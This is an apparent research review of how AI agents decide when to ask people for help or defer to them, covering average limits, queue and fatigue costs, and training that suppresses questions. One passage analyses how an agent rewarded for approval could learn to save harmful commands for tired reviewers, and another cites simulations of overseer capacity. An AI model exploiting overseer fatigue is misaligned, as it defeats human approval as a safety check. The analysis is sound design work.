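With a limit of 0.5, the model asked about half as many questions as before and passed about as many tests. With a limit of 0.75, it asked fewer questions and passed more tests. Some of the original questions were routine. Given a function called triangle_area with inputs a and h, the untrained model asked whether "high" meant the height, then submitted code that failed. A model trained with a limit of 0.5 wrote the correct function without asking.

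The model improved only partly because it got better at asking for help. Training evidently made it better at programming too, since it still improved on its untrained score with limits of 1.5 and 2, where the multiplier stayed at about zero throughout training.

Training did not reliably enforce tight limits. The model trained with a limit of 0.25 met it on the 52 tasks used to select the final version, but asked 0.42 questions per task on the new ones. The model with a limit of zero did not stop asking questions within the 80 rounds of training. Both did worse than the untrained model. Noise is one likely cause. Judging by the spread in the test results, the average for a batch of 32 tasks is typically off by about 0.1 questions, which is large relative to a limit of 0.25. Training also left out the few tokens with which the model chose between asking and answering, so the penalty influenced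 that choice only indirectly.

### What an average limit allows

An average limit of one question per task permits 20 questions on one task and none on the next 19. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on the expected total cost likewise doesn't guarantee safety at every step. If a burst of questions would be harmful, the agent needs a hard limit as well. Rajput and Vogelstein, for example, ended any task after six turns and gave it a score of zero.

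Averages can also hide differences between people. Suppose an agent works for two people with 100 similar tasks each, and one allows 5 questions a day and the other 35. If a single multiplier enforces the overall average of 20, it settles at 0.8 and both people get 20 questions. With separate multipliers, the penalties would be 0.95 and 0.65, and each person would get the agreed number. Lamb and colleagues warn that pooling lets an agent break tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. Their two rewards with learned penalties keep a separate penalty for each budget. These penalties also depend on how often the agent exceeds the budget instead of on its average use, which better suits a person who can tolerate an occasional overrun but not a regular one.

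When the agent stays below the limit, the multiplier falls to zero and the agent asks whenever an answer would help at all. If only 15 of a day's tasks raise any doubt, a limit of 20 lets the agent ask about all 15, including the most trivial. The simplest remedy is to replace the floor of zero with the burden a question places on the person. With a floor of 0.2, the agent skips questions worth less than that on quiet days, and the multiplier rises above the floor only when the agent would otherwise exceed the limit.

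Finally, the limit usually applies only during training. Afterwards the agent behaves like one trained with a fixed penalty, and the multiplier no longer rises if harder tasks lead the agent to ask for help more often.

### Limits that no single penalty can meet

Some limits require an agent to mix policies. In the earlier example with ties, the best way to ask 20 questions is to ask about the ten tasks where an answer is worth 0.9 and a random ten of the 30 where it is worth 0.6. A fixed penalty leads the agent to ask 40 questions if it is slightly below 0.6 and ten if it is slightly above.

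The multiplier handles this by moving back and forth. With a step of 0.001, it goes from 0.595 to 0.615, then to 0.605, then back to 0.595. The agent asks 40, 10 and 10 questions on successive days, an average of 20, and gains 15 units a day, the same as the best random choice. But this works only while the multiplier keeps moving. If a designer stops training and deploys the latest version, the agent will ask either 10 questions every day or 40 every day.

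Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an even starker example of the problem. An agent moves between a central room and two side rooms. From the centre it must go to one of the side rooms, and from a side room it can stay or return. It must spend at least a third of its time in each side room and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. Choosing between the two available moves by coin toss at every step solves this, and the agent spends a third of its time in each room.

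No fixed set of rewards singles out the solution. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step in the centre and *λ*₁ or *λ*₂ for each step in a side room. If both are below 1, the agent returns to the centre at every opportunity and spends half its time there. If the larger one is above 1, the agent goes to that room and never leaves. If both are exactly 1, every policy earns the same, including the right one.

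The researchers address this by making the multiplier part of what the agent observes. In training, the agent learns the best policy for each of many multiplier values. In use, the multiplier keeps changing according to the standard rule, and the agent switches policies to match. The researchers prove that the long-run average then meets the limit with certainty, and that the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most *ηB*²/2, where *B* is the largest possible gap between actual use and the limit in one step. The proof requires a policy that stays strictly within the limit, and such a policy exists here because an agent can always choose not to ask for help.

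In the room example, the trained agent switched between always staying and always leaving, and on average it spent a third of its time in each side room. The more common approach, which retrains the policy as the multiplier changes, also gave the right average but reacted slowly. In one case, the policy did not change until about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier passed the critical value.

An agent that asks people questions could work in the same way. The model that Berant and colleagues trained already reads its penalty from the prompt, so little would need to be added. A short program could count the day's questions, update the multiplier and put the new value in the next day's prompt. This would also maintain the limit when the tasks change. The person would still get more questions on some days than on others, since the limit is guaranteed only over the long run.

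*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly updates the multiplier between episodes after training. It caps the multiplier at the largest tested value that keeps the average reward above 75% of the average without a penalty. A similar cap would stop one very busy day from suppressing the agent's questions for a week.

### Finding the penalty before training

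The multiplier has to be adjusted by trial and error, and each trial uses up the helper's time. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* instead calculates the penalty in advance from recorded data. In its experiments, a small language model controlled a simulated household robot that had to find objects from vague hints, while people sometimes moved the objects. At each step, a separate policy decided whether to call for assistance. The assistance came from a better-trained model or a search through possible actions, so the experiments did not test how requests tire or annoy a human helper.

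The researchers first ran the robot on 1,000 training tasks with assistance at random steps, and recorded which situations followed which. They also trained a model to estimate the chance of success from each situation. They then split the value of a situation into two parts:

value = chance of success − *r* × expected number of calls

Here *r* is the penalty for each call. Leaving aside the discounting of later steps, the robot should call for help when the value with help is higher than the value without it, which means:

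extra chance of success > *r* × extra calls

The number of extra calls includes a call's effect on later ones. Suppose help raises the chance of success by 0.3 and *r* is 0.4. If the call had no effect on later calls, it would not be worth making, because 0.3 is less than 0.4. But if it gets the robot out of a dead end and so saves half a later call on average, it adds only 0.5 calls. It is then worth making, because 0.3 is more than 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

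The paper's formula differs from this only in multiplying each expected number of calls by the corresponding chance of success. For a single call with none to follow, the rule becomes (1 − *r*) × chance with help > chance without help. This discounts the reward instead of subtracting a penalty, which favours calls on tasks that the robot will probably fail even with help.

For any *r*, the researchers can use the recorded data to compute the best decision in each situation and the expected number of calls over a whole task. They adjust *r* until that number matches the allowance. Each value they try takes minutes and needs no new calls for help. They then train the helper policy to imitate the resulting decisions, and they can reuse the same data for a different allowance.

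These are the results on 40 test tasks with vague hints, with the better-trained model as the helper:

| When the robot gets help | Success | Calls per task | Predicted calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30.0% | 0 | |
| At random steps | 47.5% | 1.1 | |
| At random steps, more often | 50.0% | 2.9 | |
| Above a difficulty threshold | 42.5% | 1.0 | |
| Above a lower difficulty threshold | 42.5% | 1.8 | |
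| Calculated rule, high *r* | 47.5% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Calculated rule, medium *r* | 62.5% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Calculated rule, low *r* | 60.0% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| At every step | 67.5% | 7.8 | |

One well-timed call per task gave most of the benefit of constant help. With only 40 tasks, the difference between 62.5% and 67.5% is two tasks, while the advantage over random calls at a similar rate is six tasks.

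The difficulty threshold did worse than random calls, even though its estimates predicted quite accurately whether the robot would fail a whole task. The estimates didn't show whether one step of help would be enough to get the robot out of trouble. The robot called for help when its chance of success was low, the helper improved the situation slightly, and the robot took over again. Soon the chance of success dropped and the robot called again, without ever getting far enough to finish.

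The predicted number of calls was accurate at high *r* but only half the actual number at low *r*, partly because a new task leads to situations that the recorded data do not cover. Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of training examples. A helper policy trained only on situations along the best path, instead of on every recorded situation, made about two calls per training task at high *r*, where the calculation had predicted 0.18. Because the calculation can greatly underestimate the number of calls, a designer could use the calculated *r* as the multiplier's starting value and let the standard rule correct it from the actual number.

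## Costs that follow the person's workload

The charges so far depend on how many questions the agent asks, not on what the person is doing when a question arrives. A penalty of 1 may be fair for a question to someone with nothing else to do, but too low if nine other questions are already waiting, or if the person has a long day of questions ahead and each one makes the later answers a little worse.

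A workload cost penalizes the agent for these effects, and the right form depends on what limits the person. A question can delay later answers if questions queue, make later answers less accurate if the person tires, or take a place that a later case might need if the person can handle only a fixed number of cases per shift. Real people have all of these limits at once, but researchers have mostly modelled them separately.

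### Queues

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model that answers a stream of queries, at most one per round. The system can return the model's answer, or it can put the query in a queue for human experts, which researchers call deferring. A wrong answer costs *c*ₑ, each deferral has a review cost, and every query in the queue has a holding cost per round. The experts are always right. If the model's answer has a chance *h* of being right and *b* queries are waiting, the system should defer when

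(1 − *h*) × *c*ₑ > *M*(*b*)

This is Chow's rule with a marginal cost of deferral, *M*(*b*), that changes with the queue. This cost is the review cost plus the expected increase in all future costs from adding one query to the queue. The system therefore defers when *h* is below 1 − *M*(*b*)/*c*ₑ.

In general, the system has to find *M*(*b*) by working backwards from the last round, as with a hard limit. A simplified case is easy to do by hand. Let an error cost 10, a review 1, and a round of waiting 0.2. The experts finish a review in half of all rounds, so each review takes two rounds on average. Assume that no more queries arrive and that nobody finishes a review in the current round. A new query behind *b* others then waits for *b* + 1 reviews, or 2(*b* + 1) rounds, which gives

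*M*(*b*) = 1 + 0.4(*b* + 1)

| Queries waiting | Marginal cost of deferral | The system defers if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 86% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 70% |
| 9 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 19 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 22 | 10.2 | Never defers |

A constant charge of 1.4 would apply the first row's cost to every row. With nine queries waiting, the system would then defer a query that the model has a 70% chance of getting right, incurring a cost of 5 to avoid an expected loss of 3.

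Further arrivals raise the cost, because the new query also holds up the ones that come after it. If the system goes on deferring one query every four rounds whatever happens, the queue takes twice as long to clear. The waiting cost doubles to 0.8(*b* + 1), and the threshold with nine queries waiting falls from 50% to 10%. (A sensible system would defer less often as the queue grew, so the right threshold probably lies between the two.)

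Raising the holding cost makes the system rely on people much less. In one set of simulations, Saketos and colleagues set the cost of an error at 2 and raised the holding cost from 0.005 to 0.5. The average queue shrank from 2.84 queries to 0.23, the share of deferred queries fell from 50% to 23%, and accuracy fell from 91% to 81%. In another set, they raised the review cost to 3, above the cost of an error, so the system stopped deferring and accuracy fell to 68%, the model's accuracy without human help.

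### Learning only from deferred cases

The threshold is useful only if the system can estimate how often the model is right. In the experiments, the model answers each question 20 times, and its confidence is the share of answers that match the most common one. Nobody knows beforehand how accurate the model is at a confidence of, say, 60%, so the system has to learn this from the experts. But it can check whether the model was right only when it defers to an expert.

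This makes underrating the model easier to correct than overrating it. A system that underrates the model defers more often, so it gets more correct answers and raises its estimate. If it overrates the model, it stops deferring and never gets the evidence that would lower its estimate.

Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level, and the system estimates this rate with the plain average of past reviews. The model has a 60% chance of being right on the first review. If it is, the estimate becomes 100%, and the system never defers at that level again. With the costs above and an empty queue, the system loses 2.6 units on each such query.

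Saketos and colleagues prevent this with deliberately cautious estimates. Their algorithm, KL-PBD, assumes the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. After *n* reviews in which the model was right a share *ĥ* of the time, it uses the smallest *q* that satisfies

*n* × kl(*ĥ*, *q*) ≤ log *T* + log log *T*

where *T* is the number of rounds and kl is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. For 100,000 rounds the right side is about 14. Ten correct answers in a row then give an estimate of only 25%, and it takes 93 in a row to get past 86%. Early on, the algorithm defers queries that it could have left to the model, but each of these reviews improves the estimate. It also still applies the marginal cost, so it explores less when the queue is long.

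The researchers tested this on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). They simulated the experts by returning the datasets' own answers through a queue with room for eight queries. The table shows the extra cost over 100,000 queries with Qwen3-4B, compared with the best policy when the model's accuracy at every confidence level is known. An error costs 1.

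| How the system decides | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious estimates (KL-PBD) | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| Less cautious estimates (KL-PBD+) | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Less cautious estimates, ignoring the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |
| Plain averages of past reviews | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| The model's confidence taken at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |

Ignoring the queue hardly matters on GSM8K, where the model is right 95% of the time and the queue is nearly always empty. On the other two datasets, it is the worst mistake in the table. The harm also depends on how fast the experts work. On MedMCQA with 50,000 queries, a policy that ignored the queue did as well as one that tracked it when the experts cleared every query immediately. When the experts finished a review in only one round out of five, the policy that ignored the queue had an extra cost of 8,605, compared with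 36 for the one that tracked it.

Using the model's confidence without correction works acceptably where that confidence is a reasonable guide to accuracy, and on NuminaMath it even beat KL-PBD over this number of queries. It fails on the medical questions, where the model is right only 79% of the time even when all 20 of its answers agree.

The results for plain averages depended heavily on luck. In one setting with a smaller model, 100 runs with identical costs deferred between 15% and 31% of queries, and their extra costs ranged from 11 to 10,658. In every setting, the runs that deferred less tended to lose more. Lowering the charge would not reliably bring back the questions suppressed in those runs, because the system has wrongly concluded that it doesn't need to ask.

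### A simpler rule for content moderation

KL-PBD has to know or estimate how often queries arrive and how fast the experts work, and it assumes that neither pattern changes. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, give a rule that needs no forecast of arrivals or staffing. Software decides whether to keep or remove each post on a social platform, and it can also send the post to a human reviewer, who may reverse the decision. The rule sends a post for review when

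*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*

Here *r* is the expected harm per period if the software decides alone, either by leaving up a harmful post or by removing a harmless one. The post's lifetime is *ℓ* periods, and *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The weight *β* is 1/√(*K* × longest lifetime), where *K* is the number of types. With one type of post and a lifetime of 400 periods, *β* is 0.05. If the expected harm is 0.5 per period, the software sends a post for review only if at most ten are waiting. If the expected harm is 0.1, the limit is two.

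The queue length serves as a rough shadow price of reviewers' time. It rises when reviewers fall behind and falls when they catch up, so the software doesn't need data on the cause.

Lykouris and Weng show the problem with a fixed threshold in a simple example. One post arrives every period, all posts are of the same type, and the reviewer gets through one every two periods on average. The best policy sends about half the posts for review, but a fixed threshold on the expected harm sends either all of them or none. Sending none leaves the reviewer idle, and sending all of them makes the queue grow until posts expire before anyone looks at them.

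In a simulation, review capacity alternated between 4,000 periods at a high level and 1,000 periods at less than a quarter of that level. The queue-based rule stayed close to the benchmark, while five policies that ignored the queue did much worse. One of those five adjusted to the arrival rates and staffing in each period, but this did not make up for ignoring the queue.

Their work also shows that cautious estimates are not always enough. In another example, half of all text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the software has no reviews of videos to learn from. Text posts stay up longer, so the rule allows more of them to wait for review. A cautious system sends videos for review too, but reviewers always take the next post from the longer queue and never get to the videos. With no evidence of whether videos are harmful, the system leaves them all up.

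Lykouris and Weng solve this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post whose review would teach the software the most about that type of post. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, reviewers saw no videos without the reserved place. With it, the software soon learned that videos were usually harmful. An agent could have the same problem if a stream of formatting questions kept a rare security question from reaching the person.

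### Fatigue

Both of these queueing models assume that reviewers never make mistakes, however much work they have. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drop that assumption. Their method, FALCON, learns when to defer to a person whose accuracy changes during a session. After *n* cases, the person's accuracy *w*(*n*) is

*w*₀ + (*w*ₚ − *w*₀) × (*n*/*n*ₚ)² during the warm-up, and

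*w*ₘ + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₘ) / (1 + exp(*k*(*n* − *n*ₕ))) after it

Accuracy starts at *w*₀, peaks at *w*ₚ after *n*ₚ cases, and then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum of *w*ₘ. It is halfway to that minimum after *n*ₕ cases, and *k* sets how steep the fall is. In one of the researchers' examples, for a session of 200 cases, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% over the first 10 cases, then falls to 98% after 50, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

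This curve gives a simple formula for the cost of fatigue. An extra question now moves every later question one place along the curve. If *m* more questions follow, all with the same stakes, the small losses add up to

fatigue cost = stakes × [*w*(*n*) − *w*(*n* + *m*)]

With 50 questions answered and 50 still to come, the cost of asking a question is 0.25 times the stakes. With 100 answered and 20 to come, it is only 0.02 times the stakes, because accuracy can't fall much further. The cost is high before the decline, when questions use up attention the person will need for later ones, so a charge that simply rises as the person tires doesn't match it.

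A tired person's answer is also less likely to be right. An agent with a chance *p* of success alone gains *w*(*n*) − *p* from an answer and loses *w*(*n*) − *w*(*n* + *m*) by asking for it, both multiplied by the stakes. The difference is *w*(*n* + *m*) − *p*, so the agent should ask only if its own chance of success is below the accuracy the person will have at the end of the session. In the first case that means below 72%, although the person is currently right 98% of the time. If the stakes vary, the agent should also save some of the person's attention for the cases that matter most.

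FALCON learns its policy by trial and error instead of using a formula. At each step it observes an image and the number of cases the person has handled so far, then chooses between a classifier's label and the person's. The reward is 1 if the final label is correct. The designer sets an upper and a lower limit on the average share of cases that go to the person, and each limit has its own multiplier. For instance, limits of 55% and 65% leave about 40% of cases to the classifier.

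The upper limit protects the person, and the lower one allows methods to be compared at the same rate of deferral. But a lower limit would be a strange choice for an agent that asks questions, because the multiplier would reward it for asking routine ones whenever it needed less help than the minimum.

The researchers tested FALCON on photographs of everyday objects (CIFAR-100), slides of colon tissue (Chaoyang), photographs labelled by emotion (Flickr10K) and microscope images of bone (MiceBone). Each session had 200 images for CIFAR-100 and 100 for each of the others. The researchers simulated the people, drawing a new fatigue curve at random for each session. The scores below are accuracies from 0 to 100, averaged over all possible shares of images deferred to the person.

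| Dataset | FALCON | Best of four methods that assume constant accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Chaoyang | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Flickr10K | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| MiceBone | 86.1 | 84.6 |

FALCON's advantage grew with fatigue. When the researchers trained every method on the fatigue pattern it would face on CIFAR-100, FALCON led by 0.8 points with people who stayed accurate, 3.8 points with normal fatigue and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue. This is consistent with the gain coming from tracking workload. But the simulation favors FALCON because fatigue depends only on the number of cases, which FALCON observes. Every case is equally tiring, the person never recovers during a session, and mistakes are no more likely on hard images than on easy ones.

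### Evidence from real reviewers

Measurements on real people are much scarcer. The best curve in this literature comes from a 1997 study by Helen Cowley and Alastair Gale of radiologists reading mammograms. According to Zhang and colleagues, the radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings, with no warm-up. FALCON still beat the other methods when its simulated person followed this curve, though that test used tissue slides instead of mammograms and involved no radiologists.

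By the formula above, a fall of 12 points means an extra question at the start of a session, with 100 still to come, costs 0.12 times the stakes. That is less than half the cost in the simulated example, but it would still rule out many questions, because an agent would need to expect an answer to raise its chance of success by more than 12 percentage points.

Approving an agent's commands may tire people faster or slower than reading mammograms, which is a search for rare signs of disease. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is closer to an agent's requests, but its testers caught so few of the planted commands overall that their declining performance during a session can explain only part of what they missed.

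*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer of an agent's actions who is assumed to be perfectly reliable for a set number of reviews. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. If reliability starts to drop after 25 reviews, the share of dangerous actions that get through is lowest, at 42%, when the reviewer sees 64% of all actions, and it rises to 57% when the reviewer sees every one.

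### Fixed capacity per shift

Many workplaces manage fatigue by limiting how many cases each person gets in a shift. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) present DeCCaF, a method that works within such limits. They object to building a constant cost for each expert into training because experts work different schedules and take days off, so a cost set for the full team is wrong when half of it is away.

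They also warn against training a classifier to do well only on the cases it will keep. Such a classifier is weakest on the cases it usually passes to people, and it has to handle those itself when people are absent. The same could happen to an agent trained with a helper who is always available.

DeCCaF divides cases into batches, such as a day's work, and the designer sets the maximum number of cases each expert can receive in each batch. Training doesn't use these limits, so a manager can change them every morning. One model estimates the classifier's chance of being right on each case, and another estimates each expert's. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's limit.

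Assigning the whole batch at once matters because the best person for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, can each take one case. On the first case, Ana has a 95% chance of being right and Ben has a 90% chance. On the second, Ana has a 90% chance and Ben has a 60% chance. If the system gives the first case to Ana because she is better at it, Ben gets the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Swapping the assignments raises it to 1.80.

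Subtracting a charge of 0.2 for Ana's time from her expected accuracy, and nothing from Ben's, leads to the same assignment. Ana then scores 0.75 against Ben's 0.90 on the first case, and 0.70 against his 0.60 on the second. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that when each person or model should handle a fixed share of cases in the long run, the best policy gives each case to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a charge specific to that person or model, called a shadow price.

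Wu and colleagues estimate these prices with a counter for each person, which works much like the multiplier for an average limit. Their method handles cases as they arrive, whereas DeCCaF needs the whole batch first. But a long-run share, like any average limit, allows Ana a very busy Monday, which DeCCaF's daily maximum prevents.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on alerts about possibly fraudulent bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts. The main baseline assigned each alert to whoever seemed most likely to be right, moving to the next best when that analyst reached capacity. In one typical scenario, errors cost 3.19 units per 100 alerts with DeCCaF, 3.55 with the baseline, 3.5 with random assignment and 4.01 with the classifier alone. DeCCaF was significantly better than the baseline in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

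Besides planning the whole batch, DeCCaF used a different model of the analysts' skills, so the planning may account for only part of the gain. The analysts also had to take about nine tenths of the alerts in every test, so the results are about which person to ask and give little evidence about when an agent should leave people alone.

Assigning cases by skill can also be unfair. The best analyst may get the hardest cases and then look worse than colleagues in performance reviews. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone some random cases, which would allow fair comparisons and show how each person's accuracy is changing.

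### What a workload cost has to observe

A queue is easy to count if all of the person's work passes through it, but usually it doesn't. Suppose the agent sees an empty queue, but the person has nine requests waiting from other agents and colleagues. In the first example of this section, the agent would use a marginal cost of 1.4 when the true one is 5. It would defer to the person a query that the model has a 70% chance of getting right, and waste 2 units. Agents that share a person therefore need to share a queue, or at least know its length.

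The agent also needs an estimate of how fast the person works, but an error in this estimate partly corrects itself. If reviews take four rounds instead of the expected two, the agent defers too much, but the charge for deferring rises as the queue grows.

Errors about fatigue have no such correction, and a queue can make them worse. A person who starts approving requests without reading them clears the queue faster, and an agent that measures only speed will treat this as extra capacity. If the person goes from finishing a review in half of all rounds to finishing one in every round, the waiting cost in the example falls from 0.4(*b* + 1) to 0.2(*b* + 1). The queue also gets shorter, so the charge falls as the answers get worse.

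FALCON's count of past cases avoids this problem, but it is crude because it leaves out the person's other work and treats a ten-second confirmation like a difficult diagnosis. Planting requests with known answers measures carefulness more directly, but detecting a fall from 78% to 66% with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors) would take about 110 planted requests early in a session and another 110 late in it. Planting that many in one day would add greatly to the person's fatigue, so the estimate has to combine results from many days or many people, which means it will miss one person's exhaustion on a particular afternoon.

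An agent that can observe fatigue may also learn to exploit it. FALCON's reward discourages this because it depends on whether the final decision is correct, and a tired person makes that less likely. If the reward depends on approval instead, the agent can gain by asking when the person is tired. Suppose a person should reject a command, and does so 80% of the time when fresh in the morning but only 30% of the time when tired in the evening. If the agent earns 1 unit of reward whenever the command runs, asking earns an average of 0.2 units in the morning and 0.7 in the evening. Unless the penalty for asking rises by more than 0.5 units during the day, training will teach the agent to save such requests for the evening.

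If the reward also subtracts 5 units for the harm that the command does, asking is worth −0.8 units in the morning and −2.8 in the evening, so the agent does best not to ask. Subtracting for harm requires someone to find out what the command did after the person approved it, which is harder than recording the approval.

A designer who cannot do that could keep the fatigue estimate out of the agent's inputs and let separate code use it, for instance to hold non-urgent requests until the next morning. But the agent may still be able to infer fatigue from the time of day or from how short the person's replies have become.

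## How training makes questions disappear or become routine

A penalty that matches the burden a question puts on the person can still keep a model from learning to ask well, because the value of a question depends on the model's skill, which is low at first. Suppose the burden is 0.1 units per question, and a well-aimed question raises the chance of success by 0.3 if the model uses the answer properly. A skilled model that aims well 90% of the time and uses 90% of the answers gains 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243 per question, so it should ask. A beginner that aims well 40% of the time and uses half of the answers gains only 0.06. With a penalty of 0.1, the beginner learns to stop asking, so it never gets the practice that would have made its questions worth more than the penalty.

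In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave a 36-billion-parameter model vague descriptions of software problems and let it ask a simulated user for details. Before training, the model did no better with the option to ask than without it.

The value of a question also keeps changing during training, rising as the model gets better at using answers and falling as it gets better at managing without them. *CLEAT* trains a second, smaller model to predict which questions are worth asking. When the researchers fitted the smaller model only at the start, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

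### Why the penalty is easier to learn from than the benefit

The model receives the penalty every time it asks for help, while the benefit appears only at the end of the task, and only in some attempts. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, makes this imbalance worse. In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

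Suppose a model makes eight attempts, asks one question in two of them, and receives a penalty of 0.1 for each question. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards differ only by the penalty, and each attempt with a question gets an advantage of −1.73. A penalty of 0.001 would give practically the same −1.73, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the penalty.

Now suppose that in one group out of three, one of the two questions leads to a success worth 1. Attempts with a question then earn 0.067 on average and the others earn nothing, so asking is worthwhile. But training still makes questions rarer, because the advantages of the attempts with a question add up to +1.97 in the group with the success and −3.46 in each of the other two.

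*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, attributes some stalled learning to groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, because no attempt scores better than the others. With a penalty for asking, learning continues in these groups, but the model learns only to avoid asking. CLEAT avoids this distortion by comparing rewards without dividing by the standard deviation.

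### When no attempt contains a question

Once questions are rare, training can hardly bring them back. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, point out that a reward for good questions gives no signal about an attempt that contains none. Their method makes five attempts per task. If the model asks in 1% of attempts, only about 5% of these groups of five contain a question, and at 0.1%, only 0.5% do. Removing the penalty then changes almost nothing, so a multiplier that overshoots can keep questions rare even after it comes back down.

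*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) shows how firmly a model can get stuck on one answer, although its experiments involved training on multiple-choice questions rather than on asking for help. In runs with too little encouragement to explore, the model stayed stuck on a single letter for at least 88% of the questions at every evaluation. In most cases it never tried a second letter, so it had nothing to compare the first with.

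Li and colleagues' remedy, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. They trained Qwen2.5 models on queries about financial tables, with GPT-4o simulating the user. Of the queries, 16% were ambiguous, for instance because they left out the year.

The information reward measures how much the user's reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is

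0.3 × ln(probability with the reply / probability without it)

with the logarithm kept between −0.5 and 2. A reply that raises the probability from 10% to 40% earns 0.3 × 1.39 = 0.42.

The ambiguity bonus depends on whether the dataset labels a query as ambiguous. The model gets +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and −0.3 for failing to ask. For a clear query, it gets −0.3 for asking and 0 for answering directly. If a query has a chance *p* of being ambiguous, asking earns a higher expected bonus when 0.6*p* > 0.3(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/3.

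The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The answer score runs from 0 to 100 and measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Rewards added | Asks about ambiguous queries | Asks about clear queries | Answer score | Answer score after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 68.3 | 65.7 |
| Information reward | 17.1% | 3.6% | 73.6 | 73.3 |
| Ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 74.4 | 70.0 |
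| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 79.5 | 76.8 |

The ambiguity bonus did most to bring questions back, and the information reward made them more useful. The bonus also has no effect if no attempt in a group asks a question, because all the attempts get the same −0.3, which cancels out in the comparison. But a single attempt that asks about an ambiguous query scores 0.6 more than the others, even if its final answer is wrong, so an occasional question is enough to start the recovery.

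The recovery also brought back routine questions. If the test queries were ambiguous as often as the dataset as a whole, about 61% of the questions from the model with both rewards were about clear queries. The same method did much better with another model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked questions about 81% of ambiguous queries and 3% of clear ones. Only about 17% of its questions were therefore about clear queries. These figures all come from single training runs, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

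Bad answers during training can also make a model ask fewer questions. When a 3-billion-parameter model played the user instead of GPT-4o, the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous queries. Li and colleagues checked eight of this simulated user's replies, and only one matched what the user was supposed to want. Training an agent on replies from tired or careless people could have the same effect.

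Another approach is to make the model ask during training. Gul and colleagues did this crudely with their warm-up on random numbers of searches. *Sibyl* (2026) more selectively trains a small model to consult a larger one. It finds steps in the small model's failed attempts where the large model would have acted differently, and replays the task with the large model's choice. It then fine-tunes the small model to consult at the decisive steps. The examples also include successes without consultation, so that the small model can still work alone.

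A model can stop asking questions, even without a penalty, if its training tasks never require them. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline questions that it couldn't answer from the information given, and to state what was missing. The finished model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, compared with 4.4% for a version trained without any. That version answered more of the answerable questions correctly (67.5% versus 57.2%), so a team that measured only correct answers would have preferred it.

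### Which questions a penalty removes

Sun and colleagues penalized questions according to the effort needed to answer them. There is no penalty if the answer is in the full task description, which the simulated user can see. The penalty is 0.1 if the user has to think about the question and then admit to not knowing, and 0.5 if the user would have to do extra work, such as inspecting code. The agent also gets a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are easy.

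In a preliminary experiment, they trained agents with and without these rewards:

| Training | Questions per task | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or bonus | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalty | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalty and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalty removed 96% of the bad questions but also 70% of the good ones, so it was less successful than the last column suggests. The good questions were probably the easy ones, which the penalty didn't apply to, but the agent apparently couldn't tell in advance which questions would be easy. If about half of its questions are bad and each of those carries a penalty of at least 0.1, the average penalty for asking is at least 0.05, and the agent learns to ask less in general. The bonus brought back about 0.3 good questions per task and hardly any bad ones.

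The preliminary experiment doesn't include task results, so we can't tell from it whether the agent needed the questions it stopped asking. The main experiments suggest that it didn't need most of them. When trained with the penalty and bonus, the agent scored 56.3 out of 100 at finding the code that needed changing, compared with 53.4 when trained without them. On web research tasks, it answered 26.6% correctly instead of 23.0%. Sun and colleagues explain that agents trained without these rewards tend to ask many poor questions instead of asking about what is holding them up. The version trained with the penalty alone asked the fewest good questions, so it is the most likely to have lost some that it needed.

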